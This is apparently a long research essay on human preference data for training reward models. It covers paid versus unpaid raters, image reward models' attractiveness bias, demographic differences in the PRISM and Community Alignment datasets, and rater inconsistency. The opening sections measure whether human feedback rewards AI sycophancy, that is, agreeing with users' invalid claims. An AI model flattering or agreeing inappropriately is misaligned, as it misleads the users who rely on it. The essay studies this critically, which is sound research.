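The last column is calculated from the others. When the two answers differed in how agreeable they were, HH-RLHF's crowd workers and Arena's voters had almost the same average preference for the more agreeable one. Their gaps differ (10.6 and 8.6 points) because Arena's paired answers were more often equally agreeable. Community Alignment's annotators had hardly any such preference. Many of them worked in languages other than English, but that doesn't explain the result, because the gap in the English data was only 0.7 points.

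Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps fell to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. They conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like flattery, but add that a reward model might still learn to favour agreement in general from examples where agreement was right.

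The datasets differed when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

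The narrower results are less certain than the overall ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category of about that size has a margin of error of around 14 points, so the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero. The language model's judgements add further error. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models as graders, the preferred answers were still more agreeable on average in all three datasets, and Community Alignment still had the smallest gap. But the models' judgements often differed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.41. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, Arena had a larger gap than HH-RLHF.

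### Where could the disagreement come from?

Reddit's voters and Anthropic's crowd workers judged different prompts, and the regressions in Movva and colleagues' study don't include the prompts, so these results don't establish that the voters like jokes and the crowd workers don't. Suppose one group of raters chooses the joking answer 60% of the time when the prompt is light-hearted and 20% of the time when it is serious. In a dataset where 90% of prompts are light-hearted, the joke wins 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 56% of the time. In one where 10% are, it wins 24% of the time. The same raters would seem to like jokes in the first dataset and strongly dislike them in the second.

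The answers differ as well. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes that people wrote the Reddit comments, whereas models wrote HH-RLHF's answers. A forum user's joke and a chatbot's may not be equally funny. Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, so a feature may be a proxy for the quality of the model that tends to use it. If the better models of the period used more headings and lists, Arena's +19 for formatting would partly reflect their better content.

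Community Alignment contains the clearest case of a result shaped by the answers annotators were shown. Answers that mentioned sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the model, prompted for diverse values, had brought up the environment unasked. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. Annotators were probably rejecting these answers as irrelevant, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

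The effect sizes aren't on a common scale either. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's participants rated answers from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's annotators only picked a favourite. Movva and colleagues compared only the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers in PRISM, and on Reddit they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's upvotes. Both rules select clear-cut cases, which should make effects look larger than they do in single votes from Arena. PRISM's +44 and Arena's +19 therefore don't show that PRISM's participants cared more.

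GPT-5 mini's coding of the features could also explain why a preference reverses, if the model consistently codes two kinds of text differently. For example, it might count sarcastic put-downs as jokes on Reddit but count only harmless puns as jokes in chatbot answers. Random mistakes can't explain a reversal, because they would pull every effect towards zero.

Reddit and Arena differ from the other three datasets and are also the two with unpaid raters, which suggests that payment may matter. But there are only ten ways to split five datasets into a group of two and a group of three, so the match could plausibly be luck. The paid raters also worked to instructions that Reddit's and Arena's voters never saw, and participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, where a joke is more likely to annoy. Other preferences don't divide by payment. PRISM's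 paid participants disliked evasive answers, much as Arena's unpaid voters did. HH-RLHF's paid workers favoured agreement about as much as Arena's voters did, while Community Alignment's paid annotators barely favoured it.

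## Does the rater's motive change the label?

If pay changes how people judge, a reward model trained on one group of paid raters should predict another paid group's judgments better than a model trained on unpaid users would. Two of the 2023 image papers allow a rough check, because both include tests of other teams' reward models.

### Reward models away from home

The table shows how accurately each model predicted the raters' choices. Kirstain and colleagues evaluated models on 500 held-out choices from Pick-a-Pic, and Wu and colleagues used the test sets of ImageReward and HPD v2.

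| Reward model | Source of its training labels | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users of a web app | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPS | Scraped Discord choices | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS v2 | Paid contractors | – | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Ratings of single images | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% |
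| CLIP-H | None | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| One person guessing another's choice | – | 68.0% | 65.3% | 78.1% |

PickScore and HPS v2 both started from CLIP-H, a network that measures how well an image matches a text and was trained without preference labels.

Guessing scores 50% on the ImageReward and HPD v2 tests but 56.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, because Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when only the user or only the model declared a tie. Under that rule, a model that always declares a tie scores 56.8% if 13.6% of the labels are ties.

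PickScore and ImageReward each beat the other on the test set from their own data source, by 9.4 and 2.2 points respectively. PickScore also led in a larger sample of its users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 of these choices to rate 45 versions of image generators by how often they won. PickScore's ratings of the same generators correlated at 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.67 for HPS and 0.49 for ImageReward. But these leads are weak evidence about motive, because each model's training data and test set also share prompts, generators and instructions.

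HPD v2 is a more informative test because neither model trained on it. Hired contractors labeled it following written guidelines, much as they did for ImageReward. If paid raters judged in a common way, ImageReward should have scored highest on it. Instead, PickScore beat ImageReward by 5.8 points, and HPS, which trained on scraped choices, beat it by 3.6.

Preference data from paid raters varies between datasets. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, did better than ImageReward on HPD v2 but got only 57.4% on ImageReward's own test. An image's appearance alone therefore predicts the choices of HPD v2's paid raters well and those of ImageReward's paid raters poorly. This may be because HPD v2's guidelines put image quality ahead of the prompt, or because its test images came from generators of very uneven quality.

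### What else differed

These comparisons leave a lot uncontrolled. The amount of training data ranged from about 25,000 choices for HPS to 645,000 for HPS v2. Size alone can't explain the results, since HPS beat ImageReward on two of the three tests with far less data. The models also differed in their starting networks, their prompts and the images their raters saw.

Training choices alone can change accuracy by about as much as a change of source. Kirstain and colleagues trained a version of PickScore to also score the chosen image above images made for other prompts. With the same labels and starting network, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%, below that of HPS. Wu and colleagues found that freezing the part of HPS v2 that processes images cut its accuracy on HPD v2 from 83.3% to 78.4%. Each drop is nearly as large as the gap between PickScore and ImageReward on HPD v2.

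The fairest comparison in the table is between PickScore and HPS v2, because both teams started from CLIP-H, trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, and had datasets of similar size. HPS v2, which was trained on paid labels, scored 3.5 points higher on HPD v2 and 2.8 points higher on ImageReward's test. The 3.5-point lead is suspect, because Wu and colleagues chose HPS v2's training settings to maximize accuracy on that test, while Kirstain and colleagues didn't tune PickScore's settings.

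The 2.8 points are harder to dismiss. They could reflect something that the two groups of paid raters shared and Pick-a-Pic's users lacked, but they could also reflect the prompts, since most of HPD v2's and all of ImageReward's came from the same collection, DiffusionDB. Testing HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic's choices would complete the comparison, but neither paper does this.

The cross-tests are consistent with motive having a modest effect or none. PickScore was trained on choices by unpaid users who never saw HPD v2's guidelines, yet it predicted a contractor's choices slightly better than another contractor did (79.8% against 78.1%). This result counts against the simple view that unpaid labels teach a model what people like while paid labels teach it only what the buyer wanted.

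### Does it help to have written the prompt?

PickScore predicted users' choices better than outside annotators did (70.5% against 68.0%). Kirstain and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this result, that it is important to take labels from real users because outsiders don't know the user's context, idea or motivation.

But knowledge that only the user had can't explain PickScore's success, because the model, like the annotators, had only the prompt and the two images. If it predicted users' choices better than the annotators did, it must have learned something general about users' tastes from half a million earlier choices.

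PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the annotators could be due to chance. With 500 test examples, the standard error of a 70% score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The standard error of the difference depends on how often only one of the two, the model or the annotators, was right. If that happened on 30% of the examples, it would be 2.4 points, about as large as the lead. The paper reports PickScore's accuracy as 70.5 ± 0.142, but the ± 0.142 covers only variation across three training runs, not variation from the choice of test examples.

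The scoring rule also favoured the model over the annotators. Under the half-point rule, the best strategy is to declare a tie unless one image has more than a 50% chance of being the user's pick. Kirstain and colleagues used a separate set of choices to tune each model's threshold for declaring a tie. The annotators could declare ties too, but no one tuned their threshold.

To estimate roughly how much users knew that outsiders didn't, we can measure how far each score lies between guessing and perfect accuracy. The outsiders covered (68.0 − 56.8) / (100 − 56.8) = 26% of that distance. One ImageReward annotator predicting another covers 31%, and HPD v2's contractors covered 30% when they compared two versions of Stable Diffusion. None of those raters had written the prompt. So outsiders guessed a user's choice only a little less well than hired raters guess one another's, which suggests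 that most of the disagreement is ordinary difference in taste rather than private intention. This comparison is only suggestive because the images and the treatment of ties differ. A better test would show users the same pair again a week later. Outsiders would be missing something real if users repeated 95% of their choices, but much less if they repeated 75%.

First-party labels seem useful for pleasing people other than the prompt's author. Kirstain and colleagues asked annotators to rank images that nine generator settings had made from captions of ordinary photographs. PickScore's win rates for the nine settings had a correlation of 0.917 with the annotators'. In a second experiment, PickScore, the aesthetics predictor and CLIP-H each selected the best of 100 images. Annotators preferred PickScore's selection to the aesthetics predictor's 85.1% of the time and to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the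 time. Neither experiment included ImageReward or HPS, so we can't say whether third-party or scraped labels would have done as well.

### Two wordings, one workforce

Instructions, as well as motive, could explain differences between paid and unpaid labels, because paid datasets have usually come with rules for raters and unpaid ones have not. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, varied the instructions while keeping the source of raters the same.

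The study recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or withdrew consent. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Some ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. After ranking, they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

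An AI-generated face may be both more attractive and better made, so a preference for it doesn't show which quality mattered to the participant. Two real photographs should be about equally realistic, so Mannering and colleagues compared the two in each set. They subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences for each participant.

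Participants ranked the more attractive face higher under both wordings (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The fidelity result is surprising because participants were using attractiveness as a proxy for image quality, while favouring attractive faces is a reasonable way to answer a question about aesthetic preference.

The association was stronger under the aesthetic wording (one-sided p = 0.028). A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.056. The study may also overstate the effect of the wording, because people who have just ranked faces by aesthetic preference may give attractiveness ratings that match their ranking more closely. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier ranking may have influenced the ratings.

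The effect of wording also looks small next to the bias itself. The researchers used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard in which unattractive real faces (average rating 34) competed against attractive generated ones (68). The generated faces led by 117 points under the fidelity wording and 131 under the aesthetic wording, which correspond to win rates of 66% and 68% on the usual leaderboard scale. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), they trailed by 3 points under the fidelity wording and led by 24 under the aesthetic wording, for win rates of 49.6% and 53.5%. Differences of 2 to 4 percentage points are hard to measure precisely with 47 people split between two wordings.

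Still, this is better evidence about the effect of instructions than the cross-tests are about the effect of pay. Everyone came from the same platform, so a difference in recruitment or payment can't explain the difference between the two groups. The result suggests that a buyer can change what raters reward by changing a few words of the instructions, without changing the raters' motives.

### What the reward models learned about faces

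Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same bias in reward models. They took 100 photographs and used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young" or "wearing hat". This gave 16,000 edited images. They measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

| Reward model | Who supplied the labels | Correlation with attractiveness |
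|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, an update of HPS v2 | Paid contractors | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Web app users | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | 0.30 |

No attribute had a stronger correlation than attractiveness for the reward models HPSv2.1, PickScore, HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Attractiveness ranked fourth for ImageReward, and its correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image in place of "a photo of a face". It was not among the five strongest correlations for the two controls, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor.

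The differences between the three models fit their raters' instructions better than their raters' pay. PickScore, the only one without paid raters, is close to HPSv2.1, while ImageReward differs from both. Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred, and HPD v2's guidelines mention personal aesthetic appeal, whereas ImageReward's annotators had to judge fidelity, harmlessness and the match to the prompt. Scoring these qualities before ranking the images may also have drawn their attention to flaws and slowed them down. In the experiment on people, slower participants showed less bias, though not significantly so.

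This still compares whole models, which differ in other ways too. The editing network may also have changed more than attractiveness. To guard against that, Mannering and colleagues ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs with attractiveness labels, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels in each of two collections.

The bias also appeared in generated images. The researchers prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to steer its output. The average attractiveness predicted by a separate network rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 pushed the images towards the opposite of the prompt, although a reward model is supposed to improve the match.

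To correct the scores, they propose a simple adjustment:

corrected score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁.

They choose the two constants to minimize

(change in the scores)² + λ × mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected scores.

Mutual information is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its score, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to leaving the scores unchanged. Suppose one face has attractiveness 0.9 and a score of 7.0, and another has attractiveness 0.3 and a score of 5.8. With β₀ = −1.5, the gap in scores shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3. The second constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

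Mannering and colleagues fitted the constants on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more from each. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. These are much lower than 0.64 or 0.68 because ordinary images differ in many ways, while the edited ones differed mainly in one attribute. Attractiveness therefore influences scores for faces, but it accounts for at most about an eighth of their variation in this sample (0.35² = 0.12).

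The correction depends on another network to score attractiveness, and that network was also trained on people's ratings. It also enforces the researchers' decision that attractiveness should count only if the prompt asks for it. I doubt every user would agree with that.

### Volunteers and paid workers on one task

Outside preference data, researchers have varied pay and purpose directly. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for distant planets. A planet dims its star slightly when it passes in front, so volunteers mark the dips in a graph of the star's brightness. Some of the dips were simulated, so the researchers had known answers to check against.

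In one experiment, 356 Mechanical Turk workers marked dips in graphs that volunteers had already marked. Each worker was randomly assigned to one of three payment schemes, all of which paid roughly $5 an hour. In the table, precision is the share of marks that were correct, and recall is the share of real dips that people marked.

| Group | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
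| Volunteers | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid per mark | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Paid per graph | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid per minute | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Volunteers found the most dips, but workers paid by the minute made the fewest false marks. The volunteers had chosen the project themselves and used a different interface and tutorial from the paid workers, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to pay.

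The three pay schemes can be compared more reliably, and they produced different labels. Workers paid per mark made 41% more marks than those paid per minute. Workers paid per graph, the usual arrangement on Mechanical Turk, spent 38% less time on each graph than those paid per minute and had the lowest recall. Paid workers can therefore have different incentives, and the choice of pay scheme mattered about as much as the difference between volunteers and paid workers.

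The workers also responded to things other than money. When Mao and colleagues asked them why they had stopped, many said they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some feared that a rejection would harm their record on the platform, and others wanted to give the researchers good data.

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) found that higher pay brought in more work without making it more accurate, while presenting the task as a way to help others did improve accuracy. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) complicates the second finding. In that study, 2,471 paid workers in the United States and India marked points in images. Some were told that the work had a meaningful purpose, some were given no explanation, and some were told that their labels would be thrown away. Workers who were told of a purpose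 did more work, but their accuracy was not significantly higher (0.676, against 0.651 with no explanation). Telling workers that their labels would be thrown away lowered accuracy to 0.614.

The effect of a rater's motive may depend on the task and the worker. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an experiment in which people did better on complex tasks when the work was a game than when it was a paid job, but equally well on simple ones. *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* (2020) cites an analysis in which money did encourage careful work among people in India, for whom Mechanical Turk can be a main source of income.

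Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) found the largest recent advantage for unpaid contributors in *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*. They run a table of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, they compared edits by ordinary visitors with edits by workers hired through Prolific. The visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate for hard-to-find facts and 1.5 times as accurate for facts that require knowledge of the field.

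People who visit a table of computer science professors often know something about computer science, and those who edit it are probably correcting entries they know to be wrong. The hired workers didn't have this advantage, so the result shouldn't be attributed to the other contributors being unpaid. In a separate part of the study, Wallace and colleagues asked contributors to choose between hypothetical tasks. The most accurate people in both groups cared about interesting work and helping others, so paid workers can be intrinsically motivated too.

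Motive can also improve data by changing who takes part. In an experiment reported in *Research as Leisure*, telling volunteers on a large science platform more about what their contribution involved, or what it was for, reduced participation but improved the quality of contributions. The paper's explanation is that the information helped people find tasks that suited them. Pay did not change, and average quality could rise without any individual becoming more careful.

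### From right answers to taste

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, but a preference label has no reference answer to check it against. The experiments show how pay and purpose affect effort, and we have to work out separately how effort affects preferences.

Random clicks would only shrink the gaps between scores, but a hurried rater may favor qualities that are obvious at a glance, such as an attractive face or a long answer. Checking an image against a complicated prompt takes more time. Low effort could therefore change which qualities score highest.

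Suppose image X matches its prompt but looks plain, and image Y is beautiful but leaves out half of what the user asked for. Careful raters choose X 70% of the time. Hurried raters barely read the prompt and choose X 20% of the time. If a fraction h of the labels come from hurried raters, the overall choice rate for X is

0.70 × (1 − h) + 0.20 × h = 0.70 − 0.50h.

X loses once h passes 40%, and a payment scheme that rewards speed has reversed the ranking without changing anyone's taste.

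Pay most plausibly affects preference labels by encouraging raters to hurry, but an unpaid app user who only wants the next picture also has a reason to hurry. If hurrying is what changes the labels, time spent per comparison should predict them better than pay does. Dataset builders could check this from their logs.

### An experiment on motive

A direct test would keep the prompts, images, instructions and interface the same and vary only pay. The obstacle is that pay also affects who signs up. Three groups could separate the two:

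1. People who answer an advertisement for unpaid volunteers and label without pay.
2. People who answer the same advertisement but learn, before they begin, that they will be paid.
3. People who answer an advertisement for paid work and receive the same pay.

Volunteers are randomly assigned to group 1 or group 2, so a difference between those groups is an effect of pay on people who were willing to work for nothing. A difference between groups 2 and 3 reflects whom each advertisement attracted. Comparing only groups 1 and 3, as existing datasets in effect do, mixes the effect of pay with the effect of recruitment.

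If the prompts are fixed, participants who want to make their own pictures may not care about the ones they judge. Each participant should therefore also write some prompts, judge the resulting pairs and keep the images. Other participants would judge the same pairs without knowing the writer's plans, and the writer would judge them again a week later. This would measure how much the writer knows that others don't, and how much of the apparent disagreement is inconsistency.

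The experiment needn't be large. Detecting a shift in the choice rate for some feature from 55% to 60%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 1,530 independent labels per group. Labels from the same person aren't independent, however. If each participant gives 30 labels, with a mild correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement rises to about 3,750 labels, or 125 people, per group. The three groups would then require 375 people in total, close to the 356 workers in the planet experiment.

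Training reward models on the results would take many more labels. Researchers would have to start every model from the same network, use equal numbers of labels from each group and test each model on every group's held-out choices. They should also train two models on separate halves of one group's labels. Those two will also disagree somewhat, and only disagreement beyond that level could count as an effect of motive.

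## Does it matter who the raters are?

Paid and unpaid work attract different people, so some apparent effects of motive may come from who signed up. Most of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered its survey were young men, and a few dozen enthusiasts had a disproportionate influence on LAION's aesthetics predictor. PRISM and Community Alignment paid every rater, kept a profile of each one and asked for personal preferences instead of setting criteria, so they allow a closer look at the raters themselves.

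### One task, 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. About 300 came from the United Kingdom and another 300 or so from the United States, and each of these groups roughly matched its country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

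Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which from then on gave two answers per turn.

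The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States and Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, while Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the order of the top ten models was largely due to chance. Only about 900 people covered the world outside the British and American samples, so the ranking for a single region may be based on only one or two hundred people.

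People also brought different prompts. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Of the links tested between a personal trait and a topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. The groups' topics still overlapped a good deal. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. People's preferences differed even within such clusters, so topic choice can't explain all the disagreement.

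Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less than when a mixed group chose. When 100 white participants chose, the population as a whole got a model it liked more than when a representative group of the same size chose, but non-white participants got one they liked less. No choice pleased everyone, and even the most popular model among Americans was the favourite in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

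### Five countries, four answers

Community Alignment came out of a larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which began with a survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language, each with four answers to choose from. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced and one was the default answer of the model Llama 3.3.

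The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each choice was scored 0 for one end, 0.5 for the balanced answer or 1 for the other end, and a person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices.

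Scores varied widely within all five countries. They clustered around the balanced point overall, but a substantial share of people in every country fell into each of the four combinations of values. A person's country is therefore a poor guide to which answer they will want.

Some of this spread would appear even if nobody had stable values, though. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each score may rest on seven choices or fewer. People who picked at random among the three value-coded answers would typically score about 0.15 away from the balanced point, and they would also be spread across all four combinations.

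The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can compare raters while holding the prompt and answers fixed. PRISM doesn't allow this, because each participant wrote their own prompts.

### Preferences that the answers hide

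Even well-chosen raters can't express a preference for or against a value that all the candidate answers share. In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". If all four candidate answers were secular, the labels would not show that some people wanted a religious one.

The study tested 21 language models on the survey's prompts, and in English nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. On average, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked the models for four answers with diverse values in a single request, those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

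Suppose people in country A choose a religious answer 80% of the time when one is available, and people in country B choose it 20% of the time. If 15% of the sets of answers include a religious one, A's raters choose it in 12% of all sets and B's in 3%, a gap of 9 points. If 60% of the sets include one, the rates are 48% and 12%, a gap of 36 points. If none do, the gap disappears, even though the two populations' preferences still differ as much as before.

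An experiment on PRISM's prompts confirms that this affects training. The researchers replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. When the judge labelled PRISM's original answers from 21 models, fine-tuning on its choices barely moved a model towards that value. When it labelled deliberately varied answers from one model, the tuned model beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The judge used the same criterion both times, so the difference came from the answers it was given.

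If two groups in PRISM seem to agree, they may have had nothing to disagree about. Community Alignment can instead overstate disagreement, because it shows people responses with conflicting values even when they asked everyday questions. The data can establish that groups differ, but not how often the difference would matter in ordinary use.

### One person, two scores

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, or because neither has a firm view. Let pᵢ be the chance that person i chooses X over Y each time the pair comes up. Averaged over people,

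(chance of agreeing with oneself) − (chance of agreeing with someone else) = 2 × variance of pᵢ.

Suppose half of all raters choose response X over response Y 90% of the time, and the other half choose X 10% of the time. Two different raters agree 50% of the time, but one rater asked twice gives the same answer 82% of the time. If everyone instead chooses at random, both figures are 50%. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns to score X and Y equally in both cases, and the only way to distinguish the cases is to ask the same raters the same question more than once.

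Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no settled preference. They searched PRISM for annotators who had contradicted themselves, starting with 136 pairs of ratings that were at least 15 points apart and had nearly identical prompts. Only 65 of these pairs also had identical answers, and in 44 of those the same model had written both.

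In each of those 44 cases, the same annotator gave identical answers scores that differed by 15 to 90 points, 35 on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 cases involved no real attitude and 14 involved a preference made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same annotator. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

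The cases show that such contradictions occur, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require counting every identical answer that one person scored twice, and the search discarded those with matching scores. The 44 contradictions would be alarming if PRISM contained 60 such repeats, but only about 2% of the total if it contained 2,000. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate from these cases. Their wider counts don't provide one either, because at the same similarity threshold they report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in one place and 24,138 out of 43,933 in another. Many of those pairs also presumably involve different answers to one prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

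Even the 44 cases may not all show someone changing their mind. Participants judged answers side by side, so a greeting might score 100 next to three bad replies and 10 next to three good ones. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and these can be identical. One of the 44 replies refers to earlier advice about investing money, and such a reply is unlikely to recur verbatim in a separate conversation, so the annotator may have seen both copies at once and moved one slider just to pick a winner.

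The same paper gives a firmer figure from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share ranged from 5% for two questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so raters as a group apparently did not find them equivalent.

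Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. I'm less convinced by this result, because they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could count as less consistent than someone who rates everything 100.

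*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, gives a better idea of how consistent people are about chatbots. It brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. Each participant talked to four models at once, then both ranked and rated the conversations. Participants had the same favourite under both methods 68.8% of the time, so in nearly a third of cases a person gave two different verdicts on the same conversations within minutes. Tied ratings may account for some of this disagreement. Participants' broader wishes seemed more stable, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, though agreeing with your own words is easier than writing the same thing again unprompted.

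### What reward models memorize about people and models

If a reward model learned what people want, it should predict the choices of raters it has never seen. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* tested this on PRISM and the balanced, English-language part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, the researchers trained the same small network 25 times on different selections of raters, so that each comparison appeared in 20 selections and was missing from five. They defined

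memorization = P(correct choice, when trained on the comparison) − P(correct choice, when not).

If the model gives a person's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.6 otherwise, memorization is 0.3.

In PRISM, memorization depended most on which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to recognize the style of popular models and had to memorize the cases in which someone preferred a less popular one. A reward model can therefore do well on PRISM by learning which of 21 chatbots from 2023 people liked, which is another reason to be careful with the dataset's group differences.

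Community Alignment's answers came from one model, so the reward models couldn't use that shortcut, and the raters mattered more. The reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of unseen annotators who had no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to bring in less educated people. The study found no difference in their English or their topics and treats the result as an artefact of how the dataset was built. It could also be a real difference in taste. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

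Much of what the reward models memorized also came from easy comparisons, in which raters had a strong preference, and the models relied too heavily on length when scoring unfamiliar answers. These findings are associations, and the measured features explained only 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. A smaller-scale repeat with a larger network gave similar results.

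### Age, topic and individual taste

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study of demographic differences. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs drawn from 28 models, all with the same pay and interface. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

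Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first with those aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Chance would shift some ranks, since many lower-ranked models were nearly level, but it should do so about equally for age, politics and ethnicity, so the larger shifts for age look real. But participants chose their own topics, so part of the age effect may come from what older and younger people asked.

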